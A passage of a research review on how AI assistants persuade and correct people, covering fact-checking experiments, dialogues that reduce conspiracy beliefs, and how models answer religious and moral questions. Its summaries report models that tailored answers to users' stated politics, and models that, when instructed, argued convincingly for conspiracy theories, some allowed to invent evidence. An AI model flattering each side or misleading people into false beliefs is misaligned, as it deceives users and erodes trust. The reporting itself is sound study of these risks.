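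A widely trusted assistant may still give different users different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes tests with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers, while Claude refused most users but engaged more with conservatives. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. PARETO could not detect either problem, because its participants rated single answers to other people's questions. A model could do well on its test and still adjust its answers to please each side in a longer conversation.

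## Experiments in which an AI tells people they are wrong

Other researchers have measured what happens when an AI tells people that something they believe is false, whereas the PARETO study did not ask participants to reconsider their own beliefs. Short AI fact-checks have had mixed results, and they do harm when the AI is mistaken. Longer answers that address a person's own reasons have worked better, usually lowering belief in a conspiracy theory by about 7 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. But several models have been about as effective at talking people into conspiracy theories as at talking others out of them.

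### Crediting a correction to an AI

The simplest experiments vary only the stated author of a correction. Myojung Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check credited to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people found a fact-check less credible when it cleared the opposing party of something bad. This motivated reasoning was significantly weaker when the credit went to an AI or a crowd, but persisted when it went to experts, with or without an AI.

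The University of Florida describes a similar result for false stories about political misconduct, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. Partisan bias was smaller when people were told that an AI, rather than human scientists, had refuted the stories.

Other evidence seems to favour human fact-checkers. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, asked 1,003 Americans to rate the effectiveness of fact-checking labels from four sources on a scale from 1 to 7. Professional fact-checkers' labels averaged 4.24, news organisations' 4.12, algorithms' 4.02 and ordinary users' 3.88. The fact-checkers' lead over algorithms was small but statistically reliable. Republicans rated all four labels lower than Democrats did.

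These findings are compatible, because one concerns average trust and the other concerns how much trust depends on party. Suppose readers whose party benefits rate their trust in an expert's fact-check at 5.5 out of 7 and their opponents rate it at 4.5, while the ratings for an AI's fact-check are 4.6 and 4.4. Both groups trust the expert more, but their ratings of the AI are closer together. Chung and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since human experts were also the most trusted source overall in their study.

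Neither result shows whether people stopped believing the false claim. Jia and Lee asked for opinions about labels in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so their respondents were probably not imagining a chatbot that could explain itself.

Two newer experiments looked at how people responded to the posts themselves, and their main results appear to conflict. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports a two-country experiment in which AI fact-checking worked mostly for progressives. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump in a simulated social media feed, and concludes that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement. Both could be right if AI fact-checks work better on Republicans than other methods do, but better still on progressives.

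### When the AI is wrong or unsure

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested fact-checks written by an AI in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web, whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and expressed uncertainty about the other 13.

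The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw ChatGPT's, one could click to see ChatGPT's, and one saw fact-checks written by a person. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

The main measure was "discernment", the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

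The contrast is weaker evidence about humans and AIs than it seems. The researchers added the human fact-checks a year later, in 2024. Each one began by saying plainly whether the headline was true or false, and then commented on the publisher's reputation. Nearly all the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT had been least helpful. The experiment therefore mostly compared clear, accurate fact-checks with vague and often unhelpful ones. Participants who saw the human fact-checks also didn't learn that a person had written them.

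Some of ChatGPT's answers made people's beliefs less accurate. When it called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. People may have taken an answer beginning "It is possible that" as partial confirmation. ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, however, so the finding about uncertainty is tentative.

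He and colleagues had better results with GPT-5.1, a much newer model, which searched the web as people talked to it. Its verdicts were right for 80 to 91 per cent of headlines, depending on the version of the chatbot and whether the headline was true. In the first of two experiments, participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after consulting a chatbot. On average, a correct verdict raised trust in a true headline by 0.93 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 0.96. For false headlines, a correct verdict lowered trust by 0.78 points and a wrong one raised it by 0.45.

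He and colleagues attribute the difference from the ChatGPT experiment to live search, more recent headlines and real conversation instead of screenshots. In their own experiment, no group rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

DeVerna and colleagues' overall result comes from a model that is now very old, and a current assistant with web search would confirm many more of the true headlines. But in the experiment with GPT-5.1, a wrong verdict on a true headline still reduced trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it, so better models make this harm less frequent without making each mistake less harmful.

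### Conversations with conspiracy believers

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI could change people's beliefs in conspiracy theories. People may have held these beliefs for years, whereas they usually judge a headline within seconds of first seeing it. Many psychologists had thought that brief corrections could do little about conspiracy theories, because believers want them to be true or treat contrary evidence as part of the plot.

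Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the theory over several rounds, responding to the participant's evidence, and the participant rated the statement again. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction persisted two months later.

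*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the procedure with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time to find out why it worked. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

| What the AI did | Model | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued with evidence, as in 2024 | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
| Gave information without trying to persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
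| Gave answers about half as long | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Took part in what participants thought was a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Argued after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Argued without facts or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Argued with evidence, as in 2024 | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message instead of having a conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
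| Discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. For example, it might ask someone who doubted the official account of the 9/11 attacks to think about the victims. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

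Friendliness seems to have mattered much less. When the researchers told the AI to be brief, it cut back on building rapport but kept most of its evidence, and beliefs changed at least as much. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so a warmer tone may still help a little.

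The average change was large for such a short conversation, but most believers did not become sceptics. In the second experiment, average belief among people who had the full conversation fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. Twenty-three per cent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who discussed something unrelated.

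### Whether people listen because it is an AI

If people changed their minds because they considered an AI impartial, the same arguments should persuade them less when they think a human is making them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people, some of whom thought they were talking to a human expert. Neither that belief nor instructing GPT-4o to sound more human made a detectable difference to how well the arguments worked.

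The "expert" label did not explicitly mention a human. Of the participants who saw it, 45 per cent clearly took the expert for a person in their comments afterwards, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes towards the Covid vaccine for *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against each participant's conspiracy theory, either openly as an AI or in the role of a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To make the disguise convincing, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours.

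Belief fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed person, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in belief change.

The researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that the "human" was real, and these sceptics may have been harder to persuade. That could have exaggerated the advantage of the human label, although a similar exclusion made no difference in the GPT-4o experiment. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, and that opinions of chatbots have worsened. Either would help explain why the AI label reduced partisan bias in the fact-checking experiments but made persuasion harder here.

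An AI label therefore doesn't reliably help, and it isn't the main reason these conversations work. A well-informed human might do as well with the same evidence, but few people know enough to answer a stranger's own reasons for doubting the moon landing, the official account of the Kennedy assassination and the Covid vaccine.

### Why a tailored answer can do more than a verdict

One of the AI's messages in *Just the Facts* explained that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. A man who thinks NASA faked the moon landing, because the flag appears to wave without wind, can look for the rod in the photographs. If he finds it, he has lost a reason for his belief, even if he distrusts AI. If he saw only the label "False", he would have to choose between his own evidence and the word of someone he may not trust.

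This makes legitimacy less important, because he can accept the point about the flag without accepting the AI's right to judge him. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 to compare people who trusted AI more and less. People with higher trust lowered their belief more, but even those with fairly low trust lowered it by nearly 11 points more than people who discussed something unrelated.

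None of these conspiracy experiments directly compared a bare verdict with a conversation. The closest test is the version in which the AI told people they were wrong but gave no evidence, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. The single tailored message worked about 79 per cent as well as a full conversation, so most of the benefit does not depend on the exchange. It is less certain how much depends on tailoring, because the researchers did not test a general message with equally good evidence.

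*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a social network experiment, offers some further support. Participants who received personalised AI replies moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer, compared with 0.1 in the control group.

Verdicts can still work when the belief is new, as the warning labels did in Martel and Rand's experiments. Someone who has just seen a headline has few reasons of their own to believe it, so a correction is easier to accept.

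### Persuading people of something false

A conspiracy believer usually can't check an AI's evidence during the conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AIs could exploit this. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved in the direction the AI argued.

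| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o under instructions to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

These results qualify the earlier finding about evidence, because people respond to invented claims as well as to specific, relevant ones. A large shift in belief therefore shows that an AI is persuasive but doesn't show that it is right.

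True arguments did have some advantages. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change someone's belief by 40 points or more. After hearing the case against a theory, many fewer participants also said they would share a post supporting it, while hearing the case for one had little effect on sharing.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse, at least immediately. After another AI told participants which claims in the conversation were false, their belief usually fell below its starting level. In ordinary life, though, someone misled by a chatbot may never get a correction.

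Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds. In about 15 per cent of these conversations it did not argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, as the pairing of Wiesenthal with Irving does.

Unlike the other recent models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories, even though the researchers told it to promote them and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. A company can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but three leading competitors had not done so when the researchers tested their models.

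### Beliefs tied to identity

In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, participants who called a conspiracy theory very important to their view of the world lowered their belief in it by 9.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 14.7 points for less important theories. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect people to change their minds less about beliefs that matter more to them.

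Belief also fell by about 7 points relative to the control group among the quarter of participants whose friends and family were most likely to share their theory. It fell about as much among religious people as among others. But Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the most committed believers may not join online studies, and they measured these changes immediately after the conversation.

Party loyalty is a harder test, because people may think the AI is biased towards the other party. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 argued with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among academic economists, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from natives one for one. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the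 AI's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less. Among people who had strongly held the view, the share who completely reversed it dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants who saw this warning also wrote and argued more, evidently using the conversation to defend themselves rather than ignoring an AI they distrusted.

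The warning's effect did not depend on whether the mistaken view was popular in the participant's own party. This suggests that party loyalty mattered mainly by shaping people's opinion of the AI. A politician can therefore weaken an AI's corrections by calling it biased, without rebutting any of them, although the corrections kept most of their effect even after the strongest warning.

These results probably don't extend fully to worldview claims. A woman who stops believing that the government hides aliens at Area 51 can usually keep her friends, her party and her church, but she may have to change much of her life if she stops believing that God revealed a scripture. Boissin and colleagues also found that dialogue reduced belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, by 5 points, half as much as it reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Moral beliefs may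 be even harder to change this way, because the kind of evidence that worked in these experiments may not bear on them.

### People who choose their AI

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the AI and paid people to read its answers. A study by He and colleagues instead let 293 people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each would use. Eighty-nine per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, while 64 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

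Correct verdicts changed people's trust about as much as they had in the first experiment, where everyone used both chatbots. Trust in true headlines rose by 1.09 points, compared with 0.93, and trust in false headlines fell by 0.85, compared with 0.78. Choosing a sympathetic AI evidently did not stop people from accepting corrections. But the two experiments had different participants, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to choose a chatbot or use both, so the slightly larger changes can't be attributed to choice.

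Conservatives and liberals began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press. After choosing, conservatives trusted the headlines that the chatbot correctly called true slightly less than liberals did.

Both chatbots also had instructions to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, which helped keep their verdicts accurate. A company selling a partisan AI would not have to include those instructions, and its customers might accept false verdicts about as readily as He and colleagues' participants did.

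People can also choose whether to consult an AI. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, participants who chose to open its fact-check were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. They had probably opened fact-checks of headlines they already believed, then ignored the answer. The fact-checks probably didn't cause the difference, because participants who saw them without having a choice had no such increase in belief.

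This seriously limits what the experiments can show about everyday use. Someone who asks Grok to check a post has chosen both the AI and the question, and can stop reading once the answer becomes unwelcome. Renault and colleagues' field data from X record what people asked and how the AI answered, but not whether they believed the answers.

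## AI answers to religious and moral questions

Few people in those experiments had to reconsider a religious doctrine or a moral conviction. Researchers have mostly studied what AI assistants say about religion and morals, and know much less about how believers respond. Assistants can explain doctrine well but seldom say whether it is true. When someone asks for advice without mentioning a faith, assistants usually answer in secular terms, which several groups of believers regard as taking a side. People rate an AI's moral advice highly when they don't know it came from an AI, but many don't want a machine to preach or make moral decisions.

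### What assistants say about doctrine

Trepczyński's *Testing AI as a Rational Theologian* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both now old models, could already interpret biblical passages correctly. Religious law is harder for AI. Kadous and Olsen's *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of advice to Sunni Muslims, cites a benchmark covering seven schools of Islamic law. The best model on that benchmark answered correctly only 68 per cent of the time and had a hallucination rate of 21 per cent, so a Muslim who asks about a contract may receive an invented ruling.

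In 2025 The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, put seven commonly googled questions to seven AI platforms for its *AI Christian Benchmark*, and seven Christian scholars graded the answers. A score of 65 meant broad agreement with the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of belief that most churches share. Only "What is the gospel?" averaged above 57. The Coalition concluded that DeepSeek and Perplexity guided readers towards Christianity, that Grok, Claude and Llama guided them away, and that Gemini and GPT-4o presented "all sides". A later presentation of the results, the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), counted two platforms that nudged readers away and three that were pluralist. It was evidently hard to judge whether an answer discouraged belief or listed alternatives.

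The grades measure orthodoxy, so a fair summary of several religions could score badly. But the scholars also found that Llama began most of its answers about whether Jesus was a real person by calling his existence "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians". Nearly all historians accept that he existed, so Llama's cautious treatment of religion made these answers less accurate.

Assistants that avoid giving a verdict in conversation will still give one when they have to answer with a number. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in various beliefs from 1 to 7. Their average ratings ranged from 5.48 to 6.07 for scientific beliefs and from 2.10 to 3.38 for religious ones.

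Guan also repeated an experiment in which people from 24 countries judged impressive-sounding but meaningless statements. They found the statements more credible from a scientist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual guru (3.69). Most of the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, but rated the scientist higher when Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics. The result is tentative because there were only two statements of each kind. It suggests that models treat religion as a separate field with its own experts, which would explain how they can rate a spiritual leader as more credible and still rate religious beliefs as unlikely.

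### Advice that leaves religion out

People need advice about a marriage or a death more often than a ruling on doctrine. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, put 150 such questions to 27 models. Only about 8 per cent of the answers mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, even counting meditation. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, the average respondent thought an answer to such questions would "maybe" refer to religion.

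The method partly explains the gap between the answers and the survey. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. The survey was also about what people would expect in a conversation "between two ordinary people", which may differ from what they want from a machine. One supposed omission was the lack of creation stories in an answer to "How old is the universe?", which was complete with the figure of 13.8 billion years.

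The complaint is more convincing when it concerns grief and guilt. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports Wingate's observation that models encourage people to confide in family, friends, teachers or a therapist, but not in a religious leader. A widow who belongs to a synagogue misses a useful suggestion when an assistant leaves out her rabbi, and including him would give other readers only a few more words to read.

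*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice matches the user's religion. It used 555 dilemmas based on the texts of seven religious traditions and, for comparison, Western philosophy. Five models answered each dilemma, and the user then pushed back once. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (it went against the tradition) to +1 (a wise companion from the tradition would endorse it).

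When the models were not told the user's tradition, scores after the pushback averaged +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and philosophy, +0.10 for Eastern Christianity, Judaism and Protestantism, and −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. One line saying the user was a practising believer raised the last two averages to +0.55 and +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised them to +0.84 and +0.71. The models could therefore give advice much more faithful to a tradition than they did by default.

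In one dilemma, a Catholic had to decide whether her dying father should have a medically assisted death, which was legal where they lived. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told she was a practising Catholic, explained that the Church could not approve, and recommended palliative care and a priest. Both points matched the guidance, and the answer scored +1. When she then asked it to "Set the faith aside for a second", it did so and concluded that her father's own choice carried "very great weight" if he was competent and under no pressure, an answer that scored −1.

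The model did what she asked, but Kadous and colleagues call this a failure to hold firm. It is a failure only if her professed faith should take priority over her later request, and believers would disagree about that. The paper also measures faithfulness against each tradition's own texts rather than the user's understanding of them, so a Catholic who rejects her church's teaching on contraception would get "faithful" advice she doesn't accept. No believers scored the answers, and one of the two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was also one of the models tested.

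### Changing religion

Questions about conversion can test whether a model treats two religions alike, because the direction of the conversion can be reversed. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another and asked for the models' thoughts. They used every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, including atheism and agnosticism, for a total of 182 questions. GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 20 models tested, rated every answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

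All 20 models treated religious groups and nonbelievers unevenly. On average, they favoured joining the Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs over leaving them, but favoured leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism over joining them. Claude models tended to discourage any change, while the others tended to encourage it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about the group's failed prophecies and the psychological difficulty of leaving it later.

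Such a warning may be justified. Jehovah's Witnesses often shun former members, so joining them carries a risk that joining a liberal Protestant church does not. Israelsen and colleagues therefore decline to call the asymmetries bias. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), an announcement from a project partner, describes them less carefully as "clear and consistent biases".

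But differences between religions can't explain everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 strongly disfavoured it. Buddhism was the same in each case, so the disagreement must come from the models. Someone considering Buddhism will get encouragement or caution depending on which model she asks.

### Moral priorities and unrequested praise

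Psychologists who use Moral Foundations Theory divide moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to rank the five concerns. All seven put care first and fairness second. Four put purity third, and the other three put it last.

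A model's description of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reasons, but the agreement is striking. Neuman and colleagues suggest four causes: training text from educated Western writers, human raters who reward answers that avoid judging people, the dominance of liberal theories in academic ethics, and companies' wish to avoid offence. They also object to calling every such difference a bias, because putting care before authority is a moral position that people can defend, unlike a prejudice or a factual error. Their objection is fair, but a user who ranks duty to parents above personal happiness still needs to know that the model's advice probably won't reflect that ranking.

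Models also express moral views without being asked. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) gave six models statements of intention and recorded whether they praised the user, criticised the user or stayed neutral. On 108 everyday actions, such as helping coworkers or misinforming a friend, the models' praise matched moral ratings from an earlier survey of 234 people quite closely, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.81. The models date from mid-2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

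The models achieved this match by constantly judging people. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed neutral in 65 per cent of its replies about news sources, but it praised or criticised everyday actions about as often as the other models did. Peterson sees a trade-off. A model that never reacts can't discourage someone from hurting a friend, but a model that reacts needs a way to tell moral questions from political ones. One test statement was "I'm overwhelmed and I'm just gonna be a feminist." Claude replied that it had no strong opinion on feminism, but then treated feminism as a symptom of stress by suggesting meditation and counselling as healthier ways to cope.

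### Tests and assistants for one tradition

Some religious groups want assistants that share their starting point. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Christian technology company Gloo, scored 20 models on 807 questions under a general standard and then a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points out of 100 lower under the Christian standard, and 31 points lower on questions of faith. The researchers attribute the drop to "Procedural Secularism", a habit of avoiding theological commitments and emphasising personal autonomy. The drop shows that the models don't answer as Christians, but a standard that rewards biblical grounding will lower the score of any answer written for a general audience, and a Muslim or humanist standard would probably do the same.

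In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) tested 14 models, separating core Christian doctrines, such as the Trinity, from matters that divide churches, such as infant baptism, and from questions on which Christians are free to differ. Telling a model to compare perspectives helped with disputes between churches but could make answers worse on core doctrines and in emergencies. A wife who feels unsafe at home and asks about her church's teaching on submission does not need a survey of interpretations. With fuller instructions, the models improved by 10.8 points at recognising when someone needed a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services.

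The best argument for a Catholic or Muslim assistant is that its users have chosen it and know roughly where its advice comes from, as they do when they visit a priest or an imam. The results from *FaithfulBench* also suggest that a page of guidance is enough to make most current models much better at the job. Demand seems large. A Bible Society director told Church Times that 25 million people were already using one app, Bible Chat.

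When an app's label is vague, users are less informed about the religious outlook they are agreeing to. A Catholic who downloads a "Bible" app, for example, has not agreed to advice from American evangelicals. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study for the Bible Society, tested four Bible apps with six questions that Christians answer differently. It found a "conservative evangelical bias", according to Rees Green's article *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* adds that the apps often presented this outlook without qualification. The study is too small to show how common the problem is.

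Even a narrower label such as "Protestant" may cover traditions that disagree. Kadous and colleagues first wrote one guide for all Protestants, and models using it averaged +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas but only +0.32 on Methodist ones. They then worked out how seven Protestant traditions would answer 50 ordinary pastoral questions. All seven would give the same practical advice on 78 per cent of the questions but disagree in substance on 16 per cent, mostly about the use of force, oaths, money and household rules. On about one question in six, a "Protestant" assistant would have to take sides or, as the revised guide does, send the user to her own church.

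Some chatbots speak as God. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* describes how the philosopher Anné Verhoef tested five that speak as Jesus, and objects to their "unblushing imitation of God". A chatbot that answers in the first person as Jesus presents its mistakes as the word of God, whereas a pastor can admit to misreading a passage.

### AI preachers and moral advisers

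The best evidence on automated preachers comes from three studies that Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues published in 2023. At a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, they surveyed 398 people who had heard a sermon from either a priest or a robot called Mindar. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, 239 people heard the same sermon from either a priest or a different robot. In both places, people found the robot less credible than the priest and gave less money after hearing it. In the third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon and found it less credible when they thought an AI had written it.

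The American result is the most relevant to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on a robot's voice or novelty. But none of the studies followed people for long, and giving less to a temple after one sermon doesn't mean someone has lost their faith. People who choose a religious chatbot may also respond differently from people who come across a robot at a temple.

In 2024 the American Bible Society surveyed roughly 2,500 Americans about AI. Christianity Today reports that 68 per cent did not think it could help with their spiritual practices, and 58 per cent did not think it would aid moral reasoning. Many respondents had probably never tried it for either purpose.

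Yet people often prefer an AI's moral advice to a human's when they don't know the source. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced the objection but did not remove it. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that people trusted moral advice less when it came from an AI than from a human. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with an AI adviser more in future than with a human one.

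These results are compatible because the studies asked for different judgements. A reader who doesn't know the author can judge only the text, and language models write clear, considerate text. Someone deciding whether to accept an adviser also asks whether it understands suffering, believes what it says and will answer for the result. Bigman and Gray found that much of the resistance came from the belief that machines can't fully think or feel. A sermon also depends on the preacher's commitment. A chatbot has nothing to give up, and a congregation may think less of a talk on sacrifice, even one it admired, after learning that the speaker has never given anything up.

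Better advice would therefore not necessarily give an AI more authority. However, there is little evidence about committed believers. Apart from the studies of preachers, this research was mostly done with the general public and covered everyday dilemmas, so it can't show whether an observant Jew would accept an AI's reading of religious law, or whether a Catholic would rate good advice lower because it came from outside the Church.

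### Did Jesus rise from the dead?

An assistant can answer this question in at least five ways, and each concedes something different. The sample answers are invented.

| Approach | Sample answer | What it concedes, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "That is a matter of personal faith, so I can't answer it." | To sceptics, that this is not a question about history |
| Attribution | "Christians believe that God raised Jesus. Most Muslims believe that he did not die on the cross. Many other people think that he died and stayed dead." | To each group, a hearing; to Muslims, that the crucifixion is in doubt |
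| Historians' views | "Nearly all historians accept that the Romans crucified Jesus and that his followers soon believed he had risen. Most don't think their methods can show whether God raised him." | To Christians, the crucifixion and the early belief; to sceptics, a method that can't confirm a miracle |
| Verdict | "Yes, the evidence shows that he rose." Or: "No, dead people stay dead." | To one side, everything |
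| From within the tradition | "Yes. Christ rose on the third day, and we hope to share in his resurrection." | To Christians, the truth of their creed |

An AI that refuses to say whether Christ was raised misdescribes what many Christians believe, although the refusal looks modest. It treats the resurrection as a private preference, whereas Saint Paul wrote that Christian faith is futile if Christ has not been raised.

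An AI that attributes a view to others can still choose what to emphasise. The Gospel Coalition rated DeepSeek's answers to this question far above the others, yet the DeepSeek answer it quotes is yes only "according to the teachings of Christianity". DeepSeek added that many scholars consider the resurrection "highly probable", without saying which scholars. Llama wrote that there was "limited empirical evidence to support or refute" it. Neither answer gives a verdict, although the Coalition presents them as opposites, but their different emphases could leave a reader with very different impressions.

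The historians' answer gives the most information about what is known, but it leaves out a real dispute between scholars. The Anglican scholar N. T. Wright has argued that the resurrection best explains the historical evidence, while the German scholar Gerd Lüdemann explained the reported appearances of Jesus as visions brought on by grief and guilt. A Christian persuaded by Wright may take the historians' silence about miracles as a polite denial that the resurrection happened.

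A verdict also depends on what the assistant assumes before it looks at the evidence. Suppose two people agree that the disciples' reports are a thousand times more likely if Jesus rose than if he didn't. One believes in a God who might well have raised him, and starts with a probability of one in ten. The other thinks miracles practically never happen, and starts with one in a billion. Given the reports, the first should be about 99 per cent sure that Jesus rose, while the second should still put the chance at about one in a million. An assistant has to choose a starting probability to give a verdict, which means deciding much of the argument about God first.

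Users can sometimes get a verdict anyway. Movieguide's *Here’s What ChatGPT Has to Say About Christianity* describes a user who demanded a one-word answer and got "Christianity". ChatGPT then added that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" the resurrection. One conversation is weak evidence of what ChatGPT usually says, and it is not evidence about whether the resurrection happened.

The Gospel Coalition recommends the last approach for every religion. The assistant would answer from the consensus of the tradition in question, then ask whether the user wanted another perspective. This suits someone who writes "I'm a Catholic preparing for Easter". But Jesus is also a prophet in Islam, and a Muslim teenager who asks the question without mentioning their faith would be told yes, which is the Christian answer. The assistant therefore has to decide which tradition to answer from before it can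 use this approach.

When a user has not mentioned a faith, it seems best for an AI to give the historians' answer and then say in a sentence or two who believes what. She learns what historians can establish and can decide for herself whether the miracle happened.

### Whether the outside view is secular

Some believers would object that this answer still takes a side, because it describes every faith from outside and gives secular historians' views first. Kadous and colleagues make a similar but broader argument about advice. In a sample of low-scoring conversations, they noticed that models presented religious rulings as options, treated guilt as something to relieve and vows as open to renegotiation, and recommended distance from difficult relatives. Each habit is defensible in secular counselling, but they argue that together the habits form "a particular normative tradition that presents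 itself as neutral".

In one of their examples, a new employee's weekly meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer. A model called Inkling correctly explained that the prayer was an obligation under Islamic law, but then advised him by a different standard, telling him that praying alone later would be "a strategic choice" and that only he could decide.

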